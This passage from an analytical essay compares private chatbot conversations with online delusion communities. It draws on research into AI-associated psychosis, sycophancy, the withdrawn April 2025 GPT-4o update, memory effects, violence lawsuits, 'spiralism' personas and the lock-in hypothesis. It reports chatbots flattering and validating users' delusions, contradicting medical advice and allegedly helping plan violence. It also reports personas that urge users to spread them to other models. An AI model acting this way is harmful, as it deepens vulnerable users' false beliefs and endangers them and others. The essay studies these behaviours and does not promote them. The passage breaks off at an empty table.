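The finding that drew most attention was that 17 of the 28, or 61 percent, were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and 8 of 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. This doesn't show that chatbots are making healthy people psychotic, because at least some of the first-episode patients had earlier psychiatric problems. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did too. Some of that medication may date from the episode itself, but by the same arithmetic at least five of the 17 had been in a psychiatric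 hospital before.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). When psychosis begins, people have strange experiences they can't make sense of and are "hungry for answers," which a chatbot will supply at any hour. Part of the difference could also come from note-taking, if doctors ask new patients more about their habits than they ask patients they have treated for years.

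Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which is 86 percent of the cases in about 57 percent of the study period. This timing suggests that the new model may have been more harmful than the old ones. However, far more people were using chatbots by then, so cases could have risen even if it was not.

Individual case reports show how hard it is to separate the causes:

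- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His illness came first.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, starting three months before she arrived at hospital. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness.
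- The man in Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had become manic after taking drugs. His chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, concludes that no reported case has shown that a chatbot caused a delusion. The researchers Columbia Magazine interviewed see no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people affected were already close to serious illness.

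There is better evidence that chatbots respond badly to people who are already deluded. In a test that Au Yeung and colleagues describe, every model went along with simulated users' delusions to some degree, and the models offered help in only about 40 percent of the turns that called for it. Psychiatric News reports that another team tested several versions of ChatGPT on statements typical of psychosis and judged that all of them responded badly too often. Newer models may be safer. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge a delusion. But these tests measure only what chatbots say, so they don't show whether the responses make a patient's illness worse.

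To settle the question, researchers need people to compare the patients with. Suppose six of 1,000 heavy chatbot users developed delusions within a year. If six of 1,000 similar people who rarely used chatbots also developed them, the chatbots probably made no difference. If only two did, the chatbots might account for the other four cases. Or early illness might have led those four people to use chatbots heavily, by keeping them awake at night when they had nobody else to talk to. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to know when the symptoms began and when the chatbot use increased.

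UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study that may help establish the dates. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. But all the participants have a mental illness, so the study won't show how often people use chatbots just as heavily and stay well.

On the more cautious reading of these cases, chatbots only amplify illness. Even then, they harm people who are becoming ill and usually don't know it yet, so a private echo chamber is not harmless. Whether a chatbot is safer than a group depends on what a group would have done to the same people.

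### Whether it needs its own diagnosis

Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments for and against treating AI-associated psychosis as a separate condition, without choosing a side. A recognised name might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots when someone becomes psychotic, much as doctors became more aware of problem gaming after the World Health Organization listed gaming disorder in 2018. Treatment could then include helping patients cut down on chatbot use and learn to test what the chatbot says. Existing estimates don't all count the same thing, and agreed criteria would let researchers do so. Regulators could log cases as they do drug side effects, and companies would find the problem harder to ignore.

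The cases also look somewhat different from ordinary psychosis. Hallucinations are rare. People withdraw from friends and family, as many psychotic patients do, but become intensely sociable with the chatbot. Unlike a radio or television, the chatbot also helps develop the delusion.

One objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that doctors already have suitable diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, and routinely record the stresses that may have set off an episode. The Vanderbilt patients had all received existing diagnoses, most often "unspecified psychosis," bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. The term also implies a cause that nobody has demonstrated. It may add to the stigma of mental illness and distract from other problems, such as chatbots that give endless reassurance to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A label can also change how people understand themselves.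 Someone recovering from a manic episode might read about AI psychosis and decide that the chatbot was to blame, and researchers would then count that person as another case.

The objections seem stronger for now, because most of the benefits don't require a new disorder. Doctors can ask about chatbots without one, and Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that they do so as routinely as they ask about drugs and alcohol. They also recommend that doctors record which chatbot the patient uses, for how long, at what time of night, and whether it has influenced any important beliefs.

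### Communities built around a delusion

In some online communities, members share a belief that a psychiatrist would probably call a delusion, such as that organised gangs are stalking them or that somebody is controlling their minds with hidden technology. These communities are a closer comparison for what happened to Brooks than the average user's social media feed. No study appears to have compared such a community with a chatbot using the same measure, so the comparison has to rest on separate evidence about groups and chatbots.

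Suppose Ruth and Daniel each come to believe a gang is following them. Ruth finds a forum of people who say the same thing is happening to them, and Daniel tells his chatbot.

Ruth gets witnesses. If 40 members write that the gang drives red cars, she will start noticing red cars, and each sighting will seem to confirm what they told her. As with the posts about headaches, many of the 40 reports may share a source. Daniel's chatbot can say that his fears make sense, but it can't say that it was followed home last Tuesday. (It could invent a story about someone who was.)

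The forum's members can also give Ruth answers to doubts before anyone raises them. They have all had to explain why their doctors and families don't believe them, and they can pass on the explanations that worked. A chatbot can produce such answers too, as Brooks's brother found, but only after Daniel mentions the doubt. Ruth also makes friends on the forum and may lose them if she decides that the gang doesn't exist, whereas Daniel can close the chat window without upsetting anybody.

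In other ways the forum restrains Ruth. Its members may not believe every detail of her story, and they can reinforce only beliefs that enough of them share, as in Madsen and colleagues' simulations.

This may help to explain why the two settings seem to suit different delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues note that the delusions in reported chatbot cases are more often grandiose than persecutory. A hundred people can easily agree that they are all victims of the same gang. They can't so easily agree that one of them is the greatest mathematician alive, particularly if several of the others think it is them. Brooks would have struggled to find a forum devoted to his genius, but ChatGPT gave him its full attention for 300 hours. (This is an inference, and there could be a simpler reason. Chatbots may just flatter people more readily than they frighten them.)

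A shared belief may also be harder for doctors to recognise as a delusion. The World Health Organization's current definition, as Au Yeung and colleagues summarise it, covers fixed beliefs that are not normal in the person's culture. An online forum is hardly a whole culture, but Ruth can point to thousands of people who agree with her, while Daniel can point only to a chatbot.

People recovering from chatbot delusions provide some evidence of what a group can restrain. The Human Line's support group has around 200 members, who talk in text channels and weekly calls. One of them, the man who had tried to rescue ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that he found conversations with any friction hard at first, because his conversations with the chatbot had none. The other members disagreed with him and took time to reply. Some had lost a marriage or a relative to a chatbot and were upset when newcomers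 still spoke of theirs with reverence. He found even this useful, because it showed him where he had been heading.

These members restrain one another because they have come to distrust the chatbots that misled them. People in a forum about gang stalking would also reply slowly and argue over details, but hardly anyone would tell Ruth that the gang doesn't exist.

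## Who shapes a private conversation and who is missing from it

Ruth could name some of the people in her forum. According to premise 3, Daniel's conversations contain nobody else, since he is the only person typing, and he stays in ordinary contact with other people, who can presumably correct him. Both claims could be literally true but misleading, because people he has never met have shaped the replies he gets, and he may never mention the mast to anyone he sees every week.

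### The people behind the replies

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the people and decisions behind a chatbot's replies. The company first trains its model on ideal answers from people or existing models. It then adjusts the model using reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts.

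When a chatbot tells Daniel that his suspicion is reasonable, its reply was shaped partly by people who have written about phone masts online, users who clicked "thumbs up" on encouraging answers, and the employees who decided how much those clicks should matter. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so Daniel may be getting the kind of flattery that pleased somebody else.

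This is a kind of crowd, but it differs from Ruth's in a way that supports premise 3. Hardly anyone in it has heard of Daniel's mast, nobody in it wants to recruit him to a cause, and it reinforces whatever he already thinks.

### One update, five days

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how much control one company has over these conversations. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

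The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users.

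A few users' approval therefore influenced what millions of others would hear, much as likes influence what Ruth sees, but Ruth can at least see the likes. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it prominently, so Daniel might have noticed only that his chatbot had become more supportive of his theory.

Online groups don't change like this. If one forum gets a reckless moderator, the others carry on as before, but nobody can restore every forum to an earlier state. A company with central control can spread a mistake very quickly and withdraw it almost as quickly, if it notices. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT began in May, after OpenAI had finished restoring the earlier version, so the withdrawal didn't solve the problem.

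### Does agreement pass for a neutral verdict?

These hidden influences matter more if Daniel treats the chatbot's agreement as an impartial judgement. Suppose an impartial engineer would agree with him 80 percent of the time if he were right and 20 percent of the time if he were wrong. Her agreement should take him from 50 percent confidence to 80 percent. Now suppose a sycophantic chatbot would agree 95 percent of the time if he were right and 80 percent if he were wrong. Its agreement should take him only to 54 percent. If he mistakes the chatbot for the engineer, a single reply leaves him 26 points too confident. (The figures are invented.)

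People seem to mistake agreement for objectivity when they have nothing to compare the chatbot with, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did when they regarded agreeable chatbots as unbiased. They may make this mistake less often when they can compare several chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say their choice gave the most objective advice. So at least some people who prefer agreement aren't confusing it with objectivity.

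Some users make such comparisons on their own. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described checking its answers against other chatbots, search engines and books. One user proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it didn't. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so they mostly found people who had already noticed the flattery. These people also swapped methods in a large online group, and Daniel has no such group.

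A chatbot that doesn't flatter can still be biased. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that most larger models lean slightly to the left on average, although the lean varies by model and issue. A chatbot's response can also depend on the language of the question. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian that it answered in English. The review also warns that people who catch a chatbot's errors in their own field may still trust it on other subjects. If Daniel were a plumber, he might notice its mistakes about boilers and still believe what it told him about radio waves.

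*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots affect each other's opinions, warns that users who discover the mirroring may lose trust in digital information more broadly. If that happened to Daniel, he might stop believing the engineers' published measurements as well as what the chatbot says about the mast.

### What the chatbot remembers

Daniel's earlier messages also shape the replies. In a study of 38 people's chat histories, Jain and colleagues gave five models ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong. The models answered with no history, with a participant's full two weeks of conversation, and with a short memory profile the researchers drew from those conversations.

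| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No measurable change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The changes are in percentage points, so a memory profile raised Gemini's rate of excusing the user from 30 percent of cases to roughly 75 percent.

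In three of the models, the short profile increased agreement much more than the full history did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. If so, a company can reduce the effect without deleting any of that information. Even conversations unrelated to the participant made three models 5 to 15 points more agreeable. Jain told MIT News that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

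Mirroring of political views depended on content. Participants rated a model's explanations of political topics a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, when the model had inferred their politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

All the participants were students, and their conversations lasted only two weeks. Jain and colleagues expect longer histories to produce stronger mirroring, but they haven't tested this. Commercial memory features may work differently from the profiles used in the study. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

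### Three weeks of advice

The second half of premise 3 is about the people around Daniel. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a sycophantic chatbot changes how people relate to friends and family. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

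By the end of the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot said they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and persisted. It was not measurably larger among people with weak social ties, so the effect doesn't seem limited to lonely people.

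People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The sycophantic chatbot group didn't spend measurably less time with other people.

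The most likely explanation is that the chatbot raised the standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the people whose gap had shrunk most tended to be the least satisfied.

In the experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported lower social satisfaction than those who used the neutral one, but this doesn't show that using a sycophantic chatbot is worse for people's social lives than using none. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it. The researchers couldn't check this against the group with no chatbot, because its members took only the first and last surveys and social satisfaction was measured in between. They could compare general well-being, and chatbot users did slightly better than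 people without a chatbot, though the evidence for this was weak.

The most important finding for premise 3 may be that people didn't spend less time with others. On this evidence, Daniel would still see his sister, but she can't correct a belief she doesn't know about. In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants to think of someone they would normally take a problem to, and then had them discuss the problem with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small, and the researchers didn't check whether people went on to have the conversation. If sycophantic chatbots make that conversation less likely, Daniel could have dinner with his sister every Sunday and never mention the mast.

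Three weeks is also too short to show slower changes. Myra Cheng, who worked on both this study and the earlier one on affirmation, told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but nobody has followed users long enough to find out.

### Who can see the conversation

When Ruth posts about the mast in an open group, other people can challenge her, report the post, or ring her to ask if she is all right. If 300 people see it and each has a 1 percent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is about 95 percent. No other person reads Daniel's message unless he shows it to someone.

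Researchers don't appear to have measured how often outsiders notice a false belief in either setting, and the advantage of being seen is easy to exaggerate. Many groups are closed to non-members. In an open group, members may mock the one person who objects, and because they can see Ruth's story, they can also reward her for the most alarming version of it.

The company that runs the chatbot can analyse Daniel's chats too. OpenAI has analysed users' chats to estimate how many users show signs of psychosis, and when a former employee ran its safety tools on Brooks's chat, they flagged the constant agreement. The company may therefore be able to detect a spiral before the user's family does. But it doesn't know how Daniel behaved before, whether he has stopped sleeping, or whether something really is wrong with the mast. His sister could find out all three, but only if she knew to ask.

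Privacy also hides the pattern from users. A man whose chatbot calls his idea brilliant can't tell that it said the same to thousands of other people that morning. In April 2025, users discovered the pattern by complaining in public, and their feedback was one reason OpenAI withdrew the update.

### The cost of leaving

The strongest point in favour of Daniel's situation is that he can stop using the chatbot tonight without anyone calling him a traitor. If Ruth says that the engineers may be right, some of her friends in the group will argue with her and others may stop speaking to her. Asch's subjects often went along with a group's wrong answer about the length of a line, and Ruth has much more to lose than they did.

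He may still lose something by leaving. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it kept no memory between sessions. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study said they had become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT's approval, and the researchers estimate that about 1.4 percent of the discussion concerned addiction. Someone who has told his family about a great discovery also has to admit that he was wrong, whether a chatbot or other people encouraged him.

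An easy exit only helps a person who wants to leave. Suppose outsiders and rival members keep raising objections, so Ruth has a 10 percent chance of serious doubt each month, but she acts on only one doubt in five because she fears losing her friends. Her chance of leaving is then 2 percent a month. Daniel's chance is the same if he always acts on his doubts but has only a 2 percent chance of having one each month. Nobody has measured these rates, so it isn't clear which of them would leave sooner. But if Daniel's sister does make him doubt, he has less to lose by listening to her.

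### Bubble or echo chamber?

Whether he listens depends on whether he is in an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber. Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber requires a community, but the rest of the definition can still be checked against a conversation with a chatbot.

Members of an echo chamber trust insiders far more than outsiders. After three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were slightly less willing to consult the sycophantic chatbot than their friends and family. Willingness to ask for advice isn't quite the same as trust, but these participants were far from trusting only the chatbot.

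Second, an echo chamber discredits outsiders. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for an early sign of this in another experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with a chatbot. People who used the sycophantic version didn't blame the other person more than people who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that approval made people less willing to repair a relationship. But that study compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people more willing to repair it.

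However, distrust could still build up over months without showing in a single conversation. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study described people drifting away from friends because ChatGPT kept telling them that anyone who objected was the problem. This is one person's impression of others, but Brooks's chatbot did much the same when it explained away his brother's alarm.

Third, an echo chamber admits only people who share its beliefs, while a chatbot has no such requirement. If Daniel says the mast is probably harmless, a sycophantic chatbot may well agree with that too, whereas Ruth's group might throw her out for saying the same. This protection is limited because people often express doubt as a question, as Brooks did, and a chatbot can answer with more reassurance.

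For most users, a sycophantic chatbot seems to produce an epistemic bubble at worst. The few people who spend months with one may end up in an echo chamber, even if they weren't careless. Nguyen argues that everyone has to rely on other people for most of what they know. Daniel, for example, can't measure a phone mast's emissions himself, so he has to trust somebody. Echo chambers exploit this dependence, Nguyen argues, so their members aren't always fully to blame for what they believe.

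## Whether the harm stays with one person

According to premise 4, any error formed in a private echo chamber stays with the person who holds it. Ruth's group could drive out to the mast together and damage it, or frighten the engineers who maintain it. Daniel may be just as sure that the mast is dangerous, but he has nobody to go with.

### Crowds that act together

Economists have studied attacks on refugees and ethnic minorities to test whether social media leads to violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) looked at Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, when about a million refugees arrived. Two charities had recorded 3,335 incidents against refugees, including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz counted the weekly posts containing the word "refugee" on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They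 also worked out where many of the page's active users lived.

In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in places with many users of the page. Between a quiet week and a heated one, the increase was larger by about 35 percent of the average attack rate in a place with one standard deviation more users. The AfD's share of the local vote did not explain the pattern.

Places where many people used the page could still differ from others in ways the researchers hadn't measured, so they also looked at what happened when people lost access. During 313 severe local internet outages, attacks were about 70 percent below average, and the link between posts and attacks disappeared. To check whether this was luck, the researchers assigned imaginary outages to random places and weeks 500 times. Only about 3 percent of these trials produced a result as strong.

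Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook spreads hatred that has other causes. Their result may also reflect a change in the timing of attacks more than in the total number, because someone who would have attacked a refugee home in March might do it in a heated week in February instead. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues raise this possibility in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), which studies Russia over a longer period.

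In the Russian study, Bursztyn and colleagues also try to separate persuasion from coordination. Pavel Durov founded VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, while he was a student in St Petersburg, and most of its first users were fellow students. Cities that happened to send more students to his university in those years got VK earlier and still had more users in 2011. The researchers used this chance variation to estimate the effect of VK itself, apart from whatever else makes a city's residents keen on social media.

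To measure persuasion, the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 2018. Half saw four harmless statements, and the other half saw the same four plus one expressing annoyance or dislike toward some ethnic groups. People said only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to admit to agreeing with the fifth. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that about 38 percent agreed with it, although only 33 percent said so when asked directly. A 10 percent increase in VK users raised the indirectly measured share by an estimated 9.5 percentage points. That effect is surprisingly large, and the estimate is imprecise.

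The evidence for coordination comes from records of hate crimes in 625 cities between 2007 and 2015. A 10 percent increase in VK users raised hate crimes by about 22 percent in cities where a nationalist party had been most popular before VK existed, but had no measurable effect where the party had been least popular. The effect was also stronger for crimes with several attackers, as one would expect if VK helped people who already shared a hatred to find each other. But ethnic hate crimes by single attackers rose too, so Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that both persuasion and coordination contributed.

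Since 2018, Germany has been able to fine large social media platforms up to €50 million if they fail to remove hateful posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* that the law reduced attacks on refugees by 1 percent for each standard deviation in a place's number of AfD followers per head. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. Social media users' attitudes toward refugees did not improve.

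A 1 percent reduction is small, but the pattern supports premise 4. The law seems to have prevented some violence by making it harder to organise, without changing anyone's mind. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that strengthens a hostile belief but doesn't introduce its user to anyone should lead to less violence than a group that strengthens the belief and also brings people together.

Isolated believers have trouble acting together even when there are plenty of them. Suppose chatbots have convinced 20 people in Daniel's town that the mast is harmful, and each of them would help to pull it down if at least five others came. There are more than enough volunteers, but none of them knows that the other 19 exist, so nobody goes. In Ruth's group, a single post asking who is free on Saturday would solve the problem. (Isolation prevents useful cooperation too. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020),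 in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, found that VK also made political protests more likely in Russian cities in 2011.)

### People whom one believer can hurt

Daniel can harm someone else even if no one else shares his belief. If his son starts getting headaches and Daniel blames the mast instead of taking him to a doctor, the boy suffers because of a belief he may never have shared. A few people whose beliefs a chatbot had encouraged have done much more serious harm to others.

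On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to treason, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. The court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with "Sarai," a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he asked how he could reach the royal family, it reportedly answered, "that's not impossible." Prosecutors said the conversations had emboldened him.

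The court established what Chail did and intended, but it wasn't deciding whether Replika was responsible. Before he joined Replika, Chail had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family, and the judge concluded that he had begun acting on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The chatbot seems to have encouraged an existing plan.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT online. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that when he told ChatGPT his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, it replied that he wasn't crazy. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions and directed them at her. The killing and the replies are well documented, but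 the claim that the replies helped cause the killing is still an allegation, and Soelberg had a history of mental instability.

Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, said he could have hurt someone after conversations with Ani, a character in xAI's chatbot Grok. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a BBC investigation of those conversations. Ani told him that xAI employees were monitoring him and named real people connected with the company, which he took as proof. It then allegedly told him that people were coming to kill him and make his death look like suicide. He went outside at 3 a.m. with a hammer and a knife, and found nobody there.

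Several lawsuits filed against chatbot companies concern violence or plans for it:

- The father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide in October 2025, alleges that Google's Gemini drew his son into a fantasy that included a planned mission near Miami International Airport. According to the complaint, as Brinsa reports it, his messages set off 38 internal warnings, but Google never restricted his account. Google says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to crisis services many times.
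- A suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a plan to help her murder him.
- Another alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it couldn't have known what he planned.
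- Victims' families and the Province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026.

No court appears to have decided in any of these cases whether a chatbot contributed to the harm. In the most recent ruling, a federal judge refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If those figures are right, this may not be a case of a chatbot agreeing with its user, though the figures don't show what ChatGPT said the rest of the time.

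These cases show that a person alone with a chatbot can still hurt others, but not how often chatbots lead to violence or how many of the people involved would have become violent anyway. A lone believer also has no fellow group members who might be alarmed by a violent plan and call the police. If the allegations about planning are true, a chatbot can also help plan violence, as an accomplice might.

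Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule, even if most mistaken users never hurt anyone. "Safer" requires only the weaker claim that the error spreads less or does less damage overall, which is more plausible. Daniel can't easily organise an attack, and people misled by a chatbot seem reluctant to share their new beliefs. But Allan Brooks's friends were excited by the theory he had developed with ChatGPT, so a belief that begins in a private conversation can still spread.

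### Spiralism

A stranger example of private beliefs becoming public is "spiralism," a quasi-religious pattern that the AI researcher Adele Lopez found in many people's conversations with chatbots. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) began with a question about what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. Lopez searched hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found something that didn't fit the description of psychosis.

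In many of these conversations, the chatbot had taken on a lasting persona that talked about spirals, awakening and the rights of AI. The user then began acting on its behalf, such as by helping to "awaken" similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez writes that most of these cases don't involve psychosis and that many seem fairly harmless, but regards most of them as parasitic. In a later comment, Lopez suggests that users act partly out of altruism and partly because the chatbot has inflated their sense of importance.

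CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30 percent of cases led to some kind of project. Some users started a subreddit, a Discord server or a website, or published a long manifesto. Others wrote "spores," texts that describe a persona in enough detail for someone to recreate it in a different chatbot, such as copying it from GPT-4o to Claude. Daniel's error would no longer be private if he posted a text that made other people's chatbots talk about masts as his does.

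Yet the posts seem to have reached few people. *The Verge* reported on Lopez's findings in 2026, and according to Brinsa's summary, many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. Some adherents seemed to be writing more for future AI models, which might learn from their posts, than for living people.

Whether such a movement grows depends on how many others each member converts. Suppose 1,000 people pick up a belief from their chatbots and each converts an average of 0.3 others. Those 300 convert 90, who convert 27, and so on, until the movement stops at about 1,430 people. If the average were above one, the movement would keep growing until it ran out of people to convert. Unanswered posts suggest that the average for spiralism is well below one, so it shows that a private belief can become public, but not that it then spreads far.

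Persuasion between people may also explain little of the movement's size. Many adherents could have arrived at the same themes separately, because they were talking to the same few models.

### The same mistake in many conversations

Statisticians call people's errors correlated when they share a cause and point the same way. Suppose 1,000 residents each estimate how far the mast's signal reaches, and each is typically wrong by about 100 metres, some too high and others too low. Most of the errors cancel out, so the average estimate will usually be wrong by only about 3 metres. But if they all rely on a chatbot that overstates the distance by 50 metres, the average will be about 50 metres too high, however many residents are included.

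Votes and juries depend partly on people's independent errors cancelling out. A chatbot that is wrong about the mast could therefore sway a town's decision even if no two residents had ever discussed it. A company can also change a chatbot's bias for everyone at once, as OpenAI did by accident with its GPT-4o update.

A chatbot that purely mirrored its users would instead give a resident who feared the mast reasons to fear it, and a neighbour who thought it harmless reasons to relax. Residents would become more certain, but their errors would go in different directions and the town's average belief would stay the same, as in Batista and Griffiths' proof. But the errors would vary only as much as the opinions people started with. If 80 of 100 residents already blamed the mast, the chatbot would make all 80 more certain.

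*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots could turn scattered opinions into a shared mistake by learning beliefs from people, repeating them to other people, and then learning from those people again. Eventually a false belief could become so dominant that new evidence can't dislodge it, which the paper calls lock-in.

In one mathematical model, a group of users and one chatbot try to estimate the same number. In each round, every user takes a fresh measurement and combines it with the chatbot's last report. The chatbot then combines all the users' estimates and reports the result. Users treat this report as independent information, although it partly consists of what they told the chatbot earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the chatbot's next report includes the double-counted evidence.

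Whether lock-in follows depends on how much weight the users and the chatbot give each other's opinions. Suppose there are 100 users, the chatbot gives each user's opinion a fifth of its stated weight, and each user does the same with the chatbot's. If every user begins with one unit of confidence, the chatbot receives 20 units, and each user takes back a fifth of that. Each user has then put in one unit and received four, without any new evidence. Lock-in follows whenever more confidence comes back than went in. With 100 users, a weight of just over a tenth on each side is enough.

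Qiu and colleagues prove that after lock-in the group will never settle on exactly the right answer. But with 100 users it may become certain of a number quite close to the truth, because the users' measurements in the model have no shared bias. The danger is greater when people start with a common prejudice, because later evidence can't correct it. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users.

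Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising chatbots would merely replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. Their formula suggests that a small one is harder to create. With a single user, one forms only if the two weights multiply to more than one, so either Daniel or the chatbot must give the other's opinion more weight than its own. A sycophantic chatbot might well do so. But if Daniel's neighbours ended up in small echo chambers of their own, they would not necessarily share his mistake.

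The evidence that lock-in is happening is still weak. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their opinions, and they converged on an extreme view on all four topics tested. The simulation used language models in place of people, so real users might resist this convergence.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed about 740,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, recorded over a year, to measure how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. After each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downward. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the same heavy users over time, all six of their measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. People may also have started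 using the chatbot for different tasks, which would change the words in their messages without changing their beliefs. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Correlated error is a problem for premise 4 that coordination research can miss. Daniel may never tell another person what he believes, but if the same chatbot has encouraged that belief in thousands of others, they can all vote for the same bad policy without organising.

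### Rare harms among a billion users

The following calculation compares how often people seriously harm others after using a chatbot or joining online groups like Ruth's, using assumed numbers throughout.

| | Chatbot | Online groups |
|---|---|---|
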